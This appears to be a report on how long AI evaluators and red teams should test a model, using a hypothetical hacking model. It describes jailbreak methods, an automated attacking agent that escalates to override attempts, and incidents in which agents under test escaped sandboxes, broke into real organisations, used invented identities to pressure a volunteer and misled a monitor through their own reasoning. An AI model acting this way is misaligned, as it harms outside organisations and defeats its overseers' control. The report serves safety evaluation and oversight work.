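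The evaluators also have to keep the set-up fixed during the test. If they change the prompt after 120 networks, the earlier runs tested a different set-up, and they should restart the count on fresh networks. The money saved by stopping early may be better spent on looking for another scaffold than on more runs of the current one.

### Rare successes

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model almost always fails, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This effectively reduces a 5-point target to 1 point and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter.

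None of the nine public-benchmark settings tested this safeguard, since the lowest success rate among them was about 5%. Pilditch tested it only on synthetic data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

In that experiment, however, Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. At the default setting, an estimate of 2.7% would probably have left the safeguard off, and the test would have ended after 120 trials. The model also can't represent a success rate below 0.25% on any task. Evaluators who expect rare successes should therefore raise the 1% setting and try the tool on simulated data first.

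A five-point interval is also the wrong standard for a rare danger, because it could contain both 0.01% and 1%. Over the 1,500 runs that the gang can afford against one company, the chance of a break-in is about 14% at a rate of 0.01%, while at 1% a break-in is almost certain.

An average over many tasks can hide the result on the one that matters. Once the average is precise enough, optstop skips the remaining tasks, and in one of the nine settings it would have stopped after trying only 54 of 200. If Tern's one dangerous ability is breaking into a power company's controls, and the test contains only one network of that kind, optstop may never run it. Even if it does, the network may get too few runs for a rare success to appear. Evaluators need a separate calculation to determine what they can claim after seeing no successes.

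The savings on public benchmarks are therefore good evidence that similar savings are possible when measuring ordinary scores, but only weak evidence for tests of rare, dangerous successes. Pilditch proposes using the computation saved on well-measured tasks for rare events and for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. For Tern, that could mean letting optstop decide when to stop runs on ordinary networks, while giving every network that resembles critical infrastructure a fixed number of runs, regardless of early results.

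## When a red team can stop searching

Tools like optstop need a fixed set-up, but a red team's job is to keep changing the attack until something works. Suppose the red team has tried for two weeks to get around Tern's refusals and failed. It has no score that might level off, so it needs another reason to stop.

### Clocks, counts and orders from above

Many red teams stop when their time is up. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six early exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Crowdworkers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had few limits on time or computation, and two exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release. With so little time, some participants in the short sessions kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder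 attacks may have gone untested.

The organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on expert teams. Only half of them published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how hard the experts had searched before they stopped. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions for future exercises, including whether the exercise has a time limit and how much time, computation, money and expertise the team used. Two years later, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* still described many exercises as closed to outsiders and reported only in terse summaries.

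Other teams stop after a set number of attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the number of attack rounds among the factors that can significantly affect red-teaming results. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), gives developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards. In those figures, attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and a team that tried once would usually find nothing.

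Red teams sometimes stop for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red-teaming. Testing often came just before a product's release, which leaves little time to continue if the team finds something. One contractor said his client's leaders had ordered his team to halt its attacks because they "want the blue team [the defenders] to win". A single interview can't show how common this is, but it is a reason for reports to state who ended the search as well as when.

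### Escalating in stages

A red team can also stop at the first confirmed finding of each type. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a framework from the Chinese company Tencent that combines this rule with staged escalation. The attacker is an AI agent that tests other companies' agents through conversation alone. The framework is designed to avoid unnecessary exchanges because each one costs money.

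The attacking agent first asks the target about its abilities. Four programs then look for different weaknesses in parallel: leaked data, misused tools, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and actions beyond the user's authority. If the target seems to lack the ability an attack needs, the program sends at most one light probe and moves on. Otherwise it starts with direct, harmless-looking questions. It tries disguised requests only if the target refuses those, and open attempts to override the target's rules only after another refusal. Once a program confirms one finding of a given type, it stops looking for more of that type. A fixed limit on rounds ends the searches that find nothing, and the report gives the total number of exchanges.

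This is a sensible way to list a product's weaknesses with little effort. It gives little information about how serious or frequent they are, because the first confirmed instance may be the mildest. A developer who repairs that one may also leave others open. The light probe is risky if the target has a tool that the first stage missed. The rule also depends on accurate confirmation. The program can check leaked data for a real password, but deciding whether a user had the authority to see a record requires judgement, so a false alarm could end that search too early.

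Tern's red team has found nothing to confirm, so it can't use this rule. The claims it can make depend on how many of its attempts have failed.

### Zero successes in n attempts

As with repeated runs, n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest value of p that the failures leave open is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

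(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be 1%. After 30,000, it could still be 0.01%, which would mean about 100 successes if the public made a million attempts of the same kind.

Statisticians have used this bound since at least 1983, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to eight public sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of that size has a 59% chance of finding nothing. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is only 0.5%, so the test is adequate for common failures.

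Kaur, who works at a security firm's research lab, also shows how to choose the number of answers to test based on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and the two are equally likely at first. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want those odds to fall to 1 to 100, which takes 915 harmless answers in a row. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000. A team could write down such a number before it starts testing and stop when it reaches it.

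A red team may learn more from the same number of attempts by counting milder failures. If judges also record answers that give partial help, the rate they measure is higher, so they need fewer attempts to detect it. But the result is then a bound on the rate of partial help, which may be less serious than full help.

### Why adaptive attackers break the bound

The 3/n rule assumes independent attempts, and a red team's prompts are often variations on a few ideas. If the model resists one version, it will probably resist the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 failures are then worth about 8,800, and the bound rises from 100 successes in a million to about 340. (Kaur treats this substitution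 as a rough guide only.)

Repeating the same prompt causes a similar problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four, about half the responses failed. Readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from these figures.

A skilled attacker goes further and chooses each prompt in the light of the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 such probes has made one trial, the whole campaign, because the probes depend on one another. A second trial means starting again with another person and no shared notes. If five separate teams attack Tern and all fail, the exact formula gives

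1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

so nearly half of all such campaigns might still succeed.

A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if evaluators know how good the teams are. Suppose a team would get past a weak safeguard 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall by a factor of nine. Two independent failures reduce the odds by a factor of 81. Kaur invented these rates as an illustration. Tern's developer could estimate the first rate by building a version with a known gap and recording how often teams find it. The second is harder to measure because the developer would need a model whose safeguards everyone agrees are acceptable.

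Even many independent failed attacks bound the success rate only for the kind of attack the team tried. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents carrying out web browser tasks. None of 140 attacks succeeded, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on the success rate, by a slightly stricter calculation than 3/n. That bound did not extend to coding agents, where attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time in a similar test.

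Attackers who adapt also look for a model's weakest points. In *CART* (2026), an adaptive search produced a higher failure rate than replaying fixed prompts for every model tested. The gap was large for Claude, which had looked fairly robust against the original prompts. These failures included false statements and refusals of harmless requests, so not all of them breached a safeguard. The figure of 100 successes in a million applies only if people keep drawing attempts at random. Once one attacker finds a prompt that works reliably, others can copy it, and the number of successes could be far higher.

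### Forecasting from small tests

A count of failed prompts leaves out useful information. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call a prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer its elicitation probability, which is 0.1% in this case. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred prompts to forecast what would happen across many thousands.

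They forecast three quantities:

- the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among n
- the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%
- the chance of at least one harmful answer if people send n prompts once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

All three depend mainly on the few most dangerous prompts. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

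ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect such a line among the highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, the researchers set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose Tern's red team tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and the worst 10⁻³. On a line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27. The worst of 100,000 prompts would work about 2% of the time, and the worst of a million about 5%. If the team had sent each of its 1,000 prompts only once, it would probably have seen no harmful answers.

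Jones and colleagues tested their method on several Claude models. They had a helpful-only model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A forecast that is too low could lead a team to stop searching too soon. This happened with 34% of the method's forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

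Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A real attacker would be satisfied with any useful answer. To measure the probability of any such answer, the researchers ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

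A red team can also use the forecasts to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues imagined a team choosing whether to generate its prompts with Claude 3.5 Haiku or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed cost 10 to 100 times as much. The team tests a sample of prompts from each model, forecasts the worst prompt each would produce with the remaining budget, and spends that budget on the more promising one. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, choosing by forecast gave the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Forecasting is therefore a modest improvement over guessing, and it helps mainly when the choice matters most.

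Tern's red team could use the same forecast as a stopping rule, ending the search once the forecast for the worst of a million prompts fell below an agreed level. If that level were 1%, the team in the example above would have to keep searching, or the developer would have to strengthen the safeguard. However, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the original sample. They also assumed that attackers draw prompts from the same source as the testers, and did not study attackers who adapt. The forecast curve is much more informative than the 3/n rule's single bound, but a new kind of attack could invalidate both.

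### When nothing new turns up

Some red teams succeed often and want to know whether they have found all the *kinds* of failure. Software testers have a method for this. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a piece of software to see whether any cause a fault. *STADS* (2018) compares the tester to a biologist counting species, where each path through the software is a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number:

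chance that the next input finds something new ≈ species seen exactly once / inputs tried

Twelve hours into one fuzzing campaign, the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was 7 in a million, so finding one would take about 140,000 more inputs on average. Some new paths contain no vulnerability, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input finds a vulnerability. The tester can compare that limit with an acceptable risk to decide whether to continue.

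Suppose Tern's red team finally succeeds, and after 10,000 prompts it has 200 successes of 15 kinds, with four of those kinds seen only once. The estimate is 4/10,000, or one new kind per 2,500 prompts, so the team should probably continue. If the next 10,000 prompts produce no new kind, and only one kind has still been seen just once, the estimate falls to one new kind per 20,000 prompts.

No published red team seems to have used this estimate to decide when to stop testing a language model, but researchers have applied it to related problems. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to study false answers, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions that were rare or absent in its data. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "discovery rate"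 for attacks on language models, defined as the number of distinct confirmed weaknesses per unit of time. This rate measures how productive the search has been, but a team can't infer from it how much is left to find.

One obstacle is that kinds of jailbreak, unlike software paths, have no exact definition. If Tern's team splits its 15 kinds more finely, more of them will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The estimator also assumes random inputs from an unchanging source, but a red team that has found a weakness tends to exploit it, so new kinds become rarer in its results even if many remain.

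*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports this in an automated attacker that learned from its results. By round 12 of three runs, its attacks for any given harm had become 37% to 39% less varied, while its success rate was above the starting level. Part of the drop came from changes in the length of the attacks. The researchers also chose the stopping point by looking at the data, so the exact size of the drop is less certain. Still, a team that stopped such a search because it had found nothing new might have missed weaknesses in the model that a more varied attacker would find. Before relying on that rule, Tern's team should try a different attacker and see whether the count of kinds goes up.

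### Hours to break a safeguard

The UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. A successful attack therefore does little to distinguish one model from another, and the institute also reports how long success takes. Its red team often looks for a universal jailbreak, which the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* defines as a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart that, for certain kinds of malicious request, differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them.

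The figures below come from *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by the team's leader, Xander Davies, and from *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a newspaper report in The Star.

| What the red team attacked | Time to success |
|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes and 7 hours |
| Safeguards against biological misuse, and against other harmful content | 5 hours and 10 minutes |
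| The latest models from different developers | from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026, for hacking advice | about 6 hours |

The differences between types of request are almost as large as those between models, so a developer that quotes only the five hours for biological misuse could mislead readers about the model as a whole. What the jailbreak achieves also matters. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, a much more serious result than a single forbidden answer.

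The hours needed to break a safeguard also depend on who is testing it and what access they have. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and the safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so experts may soon need only a few hours to break a safeguard that now takes them many.

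A single time to success is also a very imprecise measurement. Suppose a team has the same chance of breaking through in every hour of work. One success after six hours is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from 1.6 to about 240 hours. If the team fails, a counterpart of the 3/n rule applies: after 40 hours without success, the average time needed could still be as short as 40/3, or about 13 hours. A developer that wants to claim an average of at least 40 hours would need about 120 hours of failed attempts. The chance is not really constant, since a team learns as it works, but the calculation shows that a few hours of work by one team say little about the average.

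OpenAI instead reported the robustness of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as a refusal rate. The company said Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of attempts to jailbreak the model for hacking help, a clear improvement over the 59% that GPT-5.6 Sol refused on the same test. But if an attacker picked ten such attempts at random and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. A refusal rate doesn't show how much work an expert would need to find a reliable method.

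Developers usually repair the weaknesses that a red team reports, and then the search has to start again. OpenAI retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Retesting can show that old repairs still hold, but only new attacks can find what they missed. If Tern's developer has promised that its safeguard will withstand 120 hours of expert attack, and a team breaks it after 90, the developer can't fix the fault and test for only the remaining 30. The count of hours should restart from zero, as the count of runs does when evaluators change a prompt halfway through a test.

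## Conditions for aborting a test that may do harm

To match the criminal gang, Tern's evaluators would run a version of the model that doesn't refuse, 1,500 times on each of ten networks. This would be a good test of what Tern can do, but Tern is a skilled attacker, and in any of the 15,000 runs it might target a real company. The evaluators therefore need abort conditions, which are stated events that end a test at once because the test itself may do harm. These conditions apply even if most of the budget is left and the score is still uncertain.

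### Why stronger elicitation carries more risk

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and went looking for the answers. OpenAI's technical report shows how the test itself added to the danger. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents had improvised a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a previously solved one. Agents also used the board more when they had more tokens for reasoning.

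If evaluators try to avoid under-elicitation by raising the token limit on tasks a model has failed, they give the longest runs to the tasks most likely to lead it to act outside its permitted bounds.

OpenAI also ran its agents without the safeguards of its public products. It later found in preliminary experiments that those products' software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

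A rare accident becomes likely when a test is repeated enough times. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the security firm Irregular, puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of the firm's advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, Tern's 15,000 runs would have a 78% chance of at least one incident, if the runs are independent. A pilot of 100 runs would have a 1% chance, so a pilot without incidents is almost no evidence that the full test is safe.

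### Rules from penetration tests and drug trials

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, the methods and hours allowed, and emergency contacts on both sides. The rules also specify when the testers must stop and call, for instance if a server crashes or they find traces of a real intruder. The break-in is legal only because the client permitted it, so a careful tester who finds an unlisted system asks before touching it.

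Tern's evaluators can copy most of this document, but an AI agent may not treat the list as a limit and usually has nobody to ask. It can also do a lot of damage before anyone responds.

Drug trials add an independent monitoring board, like the one that ended the propranolol trial early. The board sees the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Boards often ask for less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. Early trials also make each dose increase depend on safety. In the common "3 + 3" design, doctors give a dose to three patients and raise it if none has a severe side effect from a list fixed beforehand. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. If two or more patients at that dose are affected, the increases stop.

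Evaluators could likewise move to longer runs or a stronger scaffold only after reading the previous level's records and finding no action outside the agreed scope. But they would need far more than six runs at each level to notice something that happens once in 10,000 runs.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's main limit was a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken control of the service. After fixing the weaknesses they knew about, the responders let hacking tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

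Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's tools raised another alert on 19 July, and the company stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, 12 days after agents had reached the internet and 23 days after the June alert.

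OpenAI then had to widen the halt. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible. The company stopped related training on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had overlooked.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. They also set no limits on where Claude could search for the hidden data. The earliest case dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all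 its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began.

A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. Each run in the four cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. One ended only because the session reached an ordinary time limit, many hours after an abort condition should have stopped it. Claude Mythos 5 was preparing a second malicious software package when the session timed out.

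Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to EDRM (2026), an organisation for electronic-evidence specialists, Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured the test. Irregular traces the disclosed incidents to a single scenario, in which an invented company's name matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the address of the simulated target, but the environment was open to the internet, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real domain.

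These attacks often came hundreds of steps into a run, and Irregular's monitoring missed them because normal behaviour in a hacking test already looks suspicious. Irregular disabled the scenario and reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one customer. Its account gives no dates for the runs. Blaming a single scenario seems too narrow, since Anthropic's cases involved several.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on because human attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, which shows that a rate measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the rate in another.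 In the worst case, Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

AISI's sandbox kept the agents out of the institute's other systems. But the instructions didn't forbid attacks on outsiders, and AISI had no dedicated monitor watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. Almost all of the delay in stopping the test came from AISI not noticing the activity sooner.

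### Halts and the terms for restarting

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic then paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until Anthropic had a better monitor.

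Outside testers who work with unreleased models and reduced hacking safeguards now have to commit to these practices:

- Run the test in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
- First have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
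- State in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction ("do not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves its scope.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

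OpenAI decides separately for each kind of work whether it may restart. The conditions for restarting include a restricted environment and network, controls on prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym remained disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically clear less risky hacking tests either. By September, it had also paused some other work on its models over safety concerns (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

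Outsiders could more easily check compliance with Anthropic's terms, because most of them describe something an evaluator either did or didn't do before the run. OpenAI's report names the kinds of safeguard it requires but not the result that would count as passing.

### Choosing a trigger

An abort condition needs a trigger that someone can observe during the test. "Stop if Tern intends harm" is useless because nobody can observe intent directly, and a model's stated reasoning can mislead. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, the actions and their results.

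A connection to an address outside the simulation is a much better trigger for aborting a test, because it doesn't depend on what the model believes and ordinary work on the task should never cause it. But if evaluators let agents download tools from a public code-sharing site, this trigger could miss an attack on the site's users made through the allowed connection, so evaluators also need a monitor that judges what the agent does there.

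Such a monitor will raise false alarms. If it flags 1% of harmless runs, Tern's 15,000 runs will produce about 150 false alarms and perhaps one or two real ones. People who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Similarly, in Anthropic's training, human reviewers sometimes approved environments that the automated monitors had correctly flagged.

### Who can stop the test, and how fast

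The people who received OpenAI's June alert understood that an evaluation was causing the trouble, and they let it continue. OpenAI now pages staff about severe alerts at any hour and expects teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, they would have had to stop the June run, because the alarm was real. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart.

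The rule can cause long delays. If each of Tern's 150 false alarms paused the whole test for 30 minutes, the pauses would total 75 hours. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. Evaluators on that schedule would have a strong reason to declare alarms false, so the person who decides should not be responsible for the deadline. A drug trial's monitoring board is independent of the company for much the same reason. The evaluators can also save time by pausing only the flagged run at first, unless the alarm suggests that other runs are involved.

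Software should carry out the first step. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task matters because a persistent model may try to get round a block. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 record through a milder product filter, which refuses an action but lets the agent carry on. The filter would have refused 66% of the actions, and in a limited number of replays the model often tried something similar after a refusal. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

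Evaluators can't rely on the model to abort the test. In one of Anthropic's cases, a research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real, but in most replays from the same record it kept going. Reminders also lose their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action.

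Still, a model should be able to end a test run itself. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the January case that the model broke into outside systems after being "unable to abort its task". A command that ends the run and calls a person takes almost no work to add.

### Testing the repair before a restart

OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the weakness of fixing only known faults. The repairs addressed the faults responders had found, but agents reached the internet by another route within about a day.

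If incidents are rare, clean runs alone can't show that a repair has worked. Under the 3/n rule, evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. They have to rely more on changes they can inspect directly, such as removing a network connection. They should also let the model that escaped try to escape again, under supervision and inside a second sandbox.

Tern's evaluators could write their abort conditions as follows.

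| Event | First response | What stops | Before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern contacts an address outside the simulation | The network control cuts the connection | All runs with that set-up | The team closes the route, and Tern fails to get out in a supervised attempt |
| The monitor flags tampering with the sandbox | The monitor ends the run and pages the duty officer | All runs after 30 minutes, unless the officer shows that the alarm was false | An engineer from outside the team approves the repair |
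| Separate runs exchange messages | The duty officer ends them | Every run of Tern, including those in other tests | The team removes the channel and reads the records of all the runs that used it |
| An outsider reports an attack that could be Tern's | The duty officer pauses testing | Every run of Tern | The team rules Tern out, or warns those affected and repairs the fault |
| The monitor fails | The testing software ends the current runs | All runs that depend on it | The monitor catches a violation that the team has planted |

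### Scores and realism after an abort

An aborted run is a censored result, and counting it as a failure is particularly misleading. Tern may have left the simulation because it was stuck, or because it was more resourceful than the evaluators expected. The evaluators should list aborted runs separately and, as with the disputed failures, give two scores, one counting them as failures and the other as successes.

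Strict limits can also make the test less realistic. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their value without internet access, since real attackers depend on it. If the gang can look up a newly published weakness and Tern can't, the test will underestimate what the gang could do. AISI plans to keep some access but control it in detail and require a reason each time. Tern's evaluators could get much of the same benefit by copying the public pages and tools Tern needs into the simulation. If they still can't make a more realistic test safe, the developer can skip it and add the identity checks and monitoring as though Tern had crossed the threshold.

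## What rules require and developers disclose about testing effort

So far Tern's developer has had to satisfy only itself that it tested the model hard enough. If it sells Tern in the European Union, it must also satisfy a regulator. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

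Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which applies to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that they do.

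### How much effort the Code requires

Under Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers must test models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The appendix's examples of what developers can adjust include the computation a model uses during a test, its scaffold and tools, the prompts, and further training.

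It also sets two minimum standards. Developers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, which for Tern means the criminal gang. They must also test the model in the way people are likely to use it, including with integrations they are only considering. Integrations already in use for similar models count too, if developers know of them and can't rule out similar use of their own model. If security firms have connected a rival's model to commercial network scanners, Tern's evaluators probably have to test Tern with a scanner too.

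Evaluators can check whether a test met these two standards. The duty to minimise under-elicitation is harder to fulfil, because another week of work might always reduce the risk a little. In practice the state of the art limits this duty, since a developer can show that its methods match the best in use. That limit rises whenever somebody finds a better method. One of the Code's introductory clauses allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. This exception might cover a small model that can't carry out any step of a break-in, but it doesn't cover Tern, which solved 45 networks.

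The required red-teaming effort depends on how much the developer relies on its safeguards. Developers must test these "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to their role in the decision that the risk is acceptable, including against jailbreaks and attempts to train the safeguards away. If Tern's developer argues that Tern may be able to break into networks but will refuse to, the case depends entirely on the refusals, and the red team has to search hard for ways around them. If the developer relies mainly on identity checks, the red team should spend more of its time testing those. This is a sensible way to divide effort, but the appendix doesn't translate it into hours or attempts.

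The appendix's requirements for staff and computation are similarly general, with no figures for tokens, money or staff numbers. Evaluation teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk in question. Suggested qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The computing budget must be large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Teams also need engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Both are among METR's main examples of spurious failures.

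### Twenty working days

Under the appendix, teams must have enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Its only figure for the length of a test is "at least 20 business days", given as an example of what would suit most risks and evaluation methods. Because it is an example, the figure is guidance and not a legal minimum, despite the words "at least". A developer that allows 12 days hasn't automatically broken its commitment, but it would have to explain why that was adequate for the risk and the method. The explanation would be harder to accept for a new method than for a familiar one.

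Twenty working days is about four weeks, and testing the model takes up only part of that time. METR's current procedure, using existing tasks and software, usually takes at least one to two weeks. A team that first has to build 100 simulated networks could use up the 20 days before it gets a useful score.

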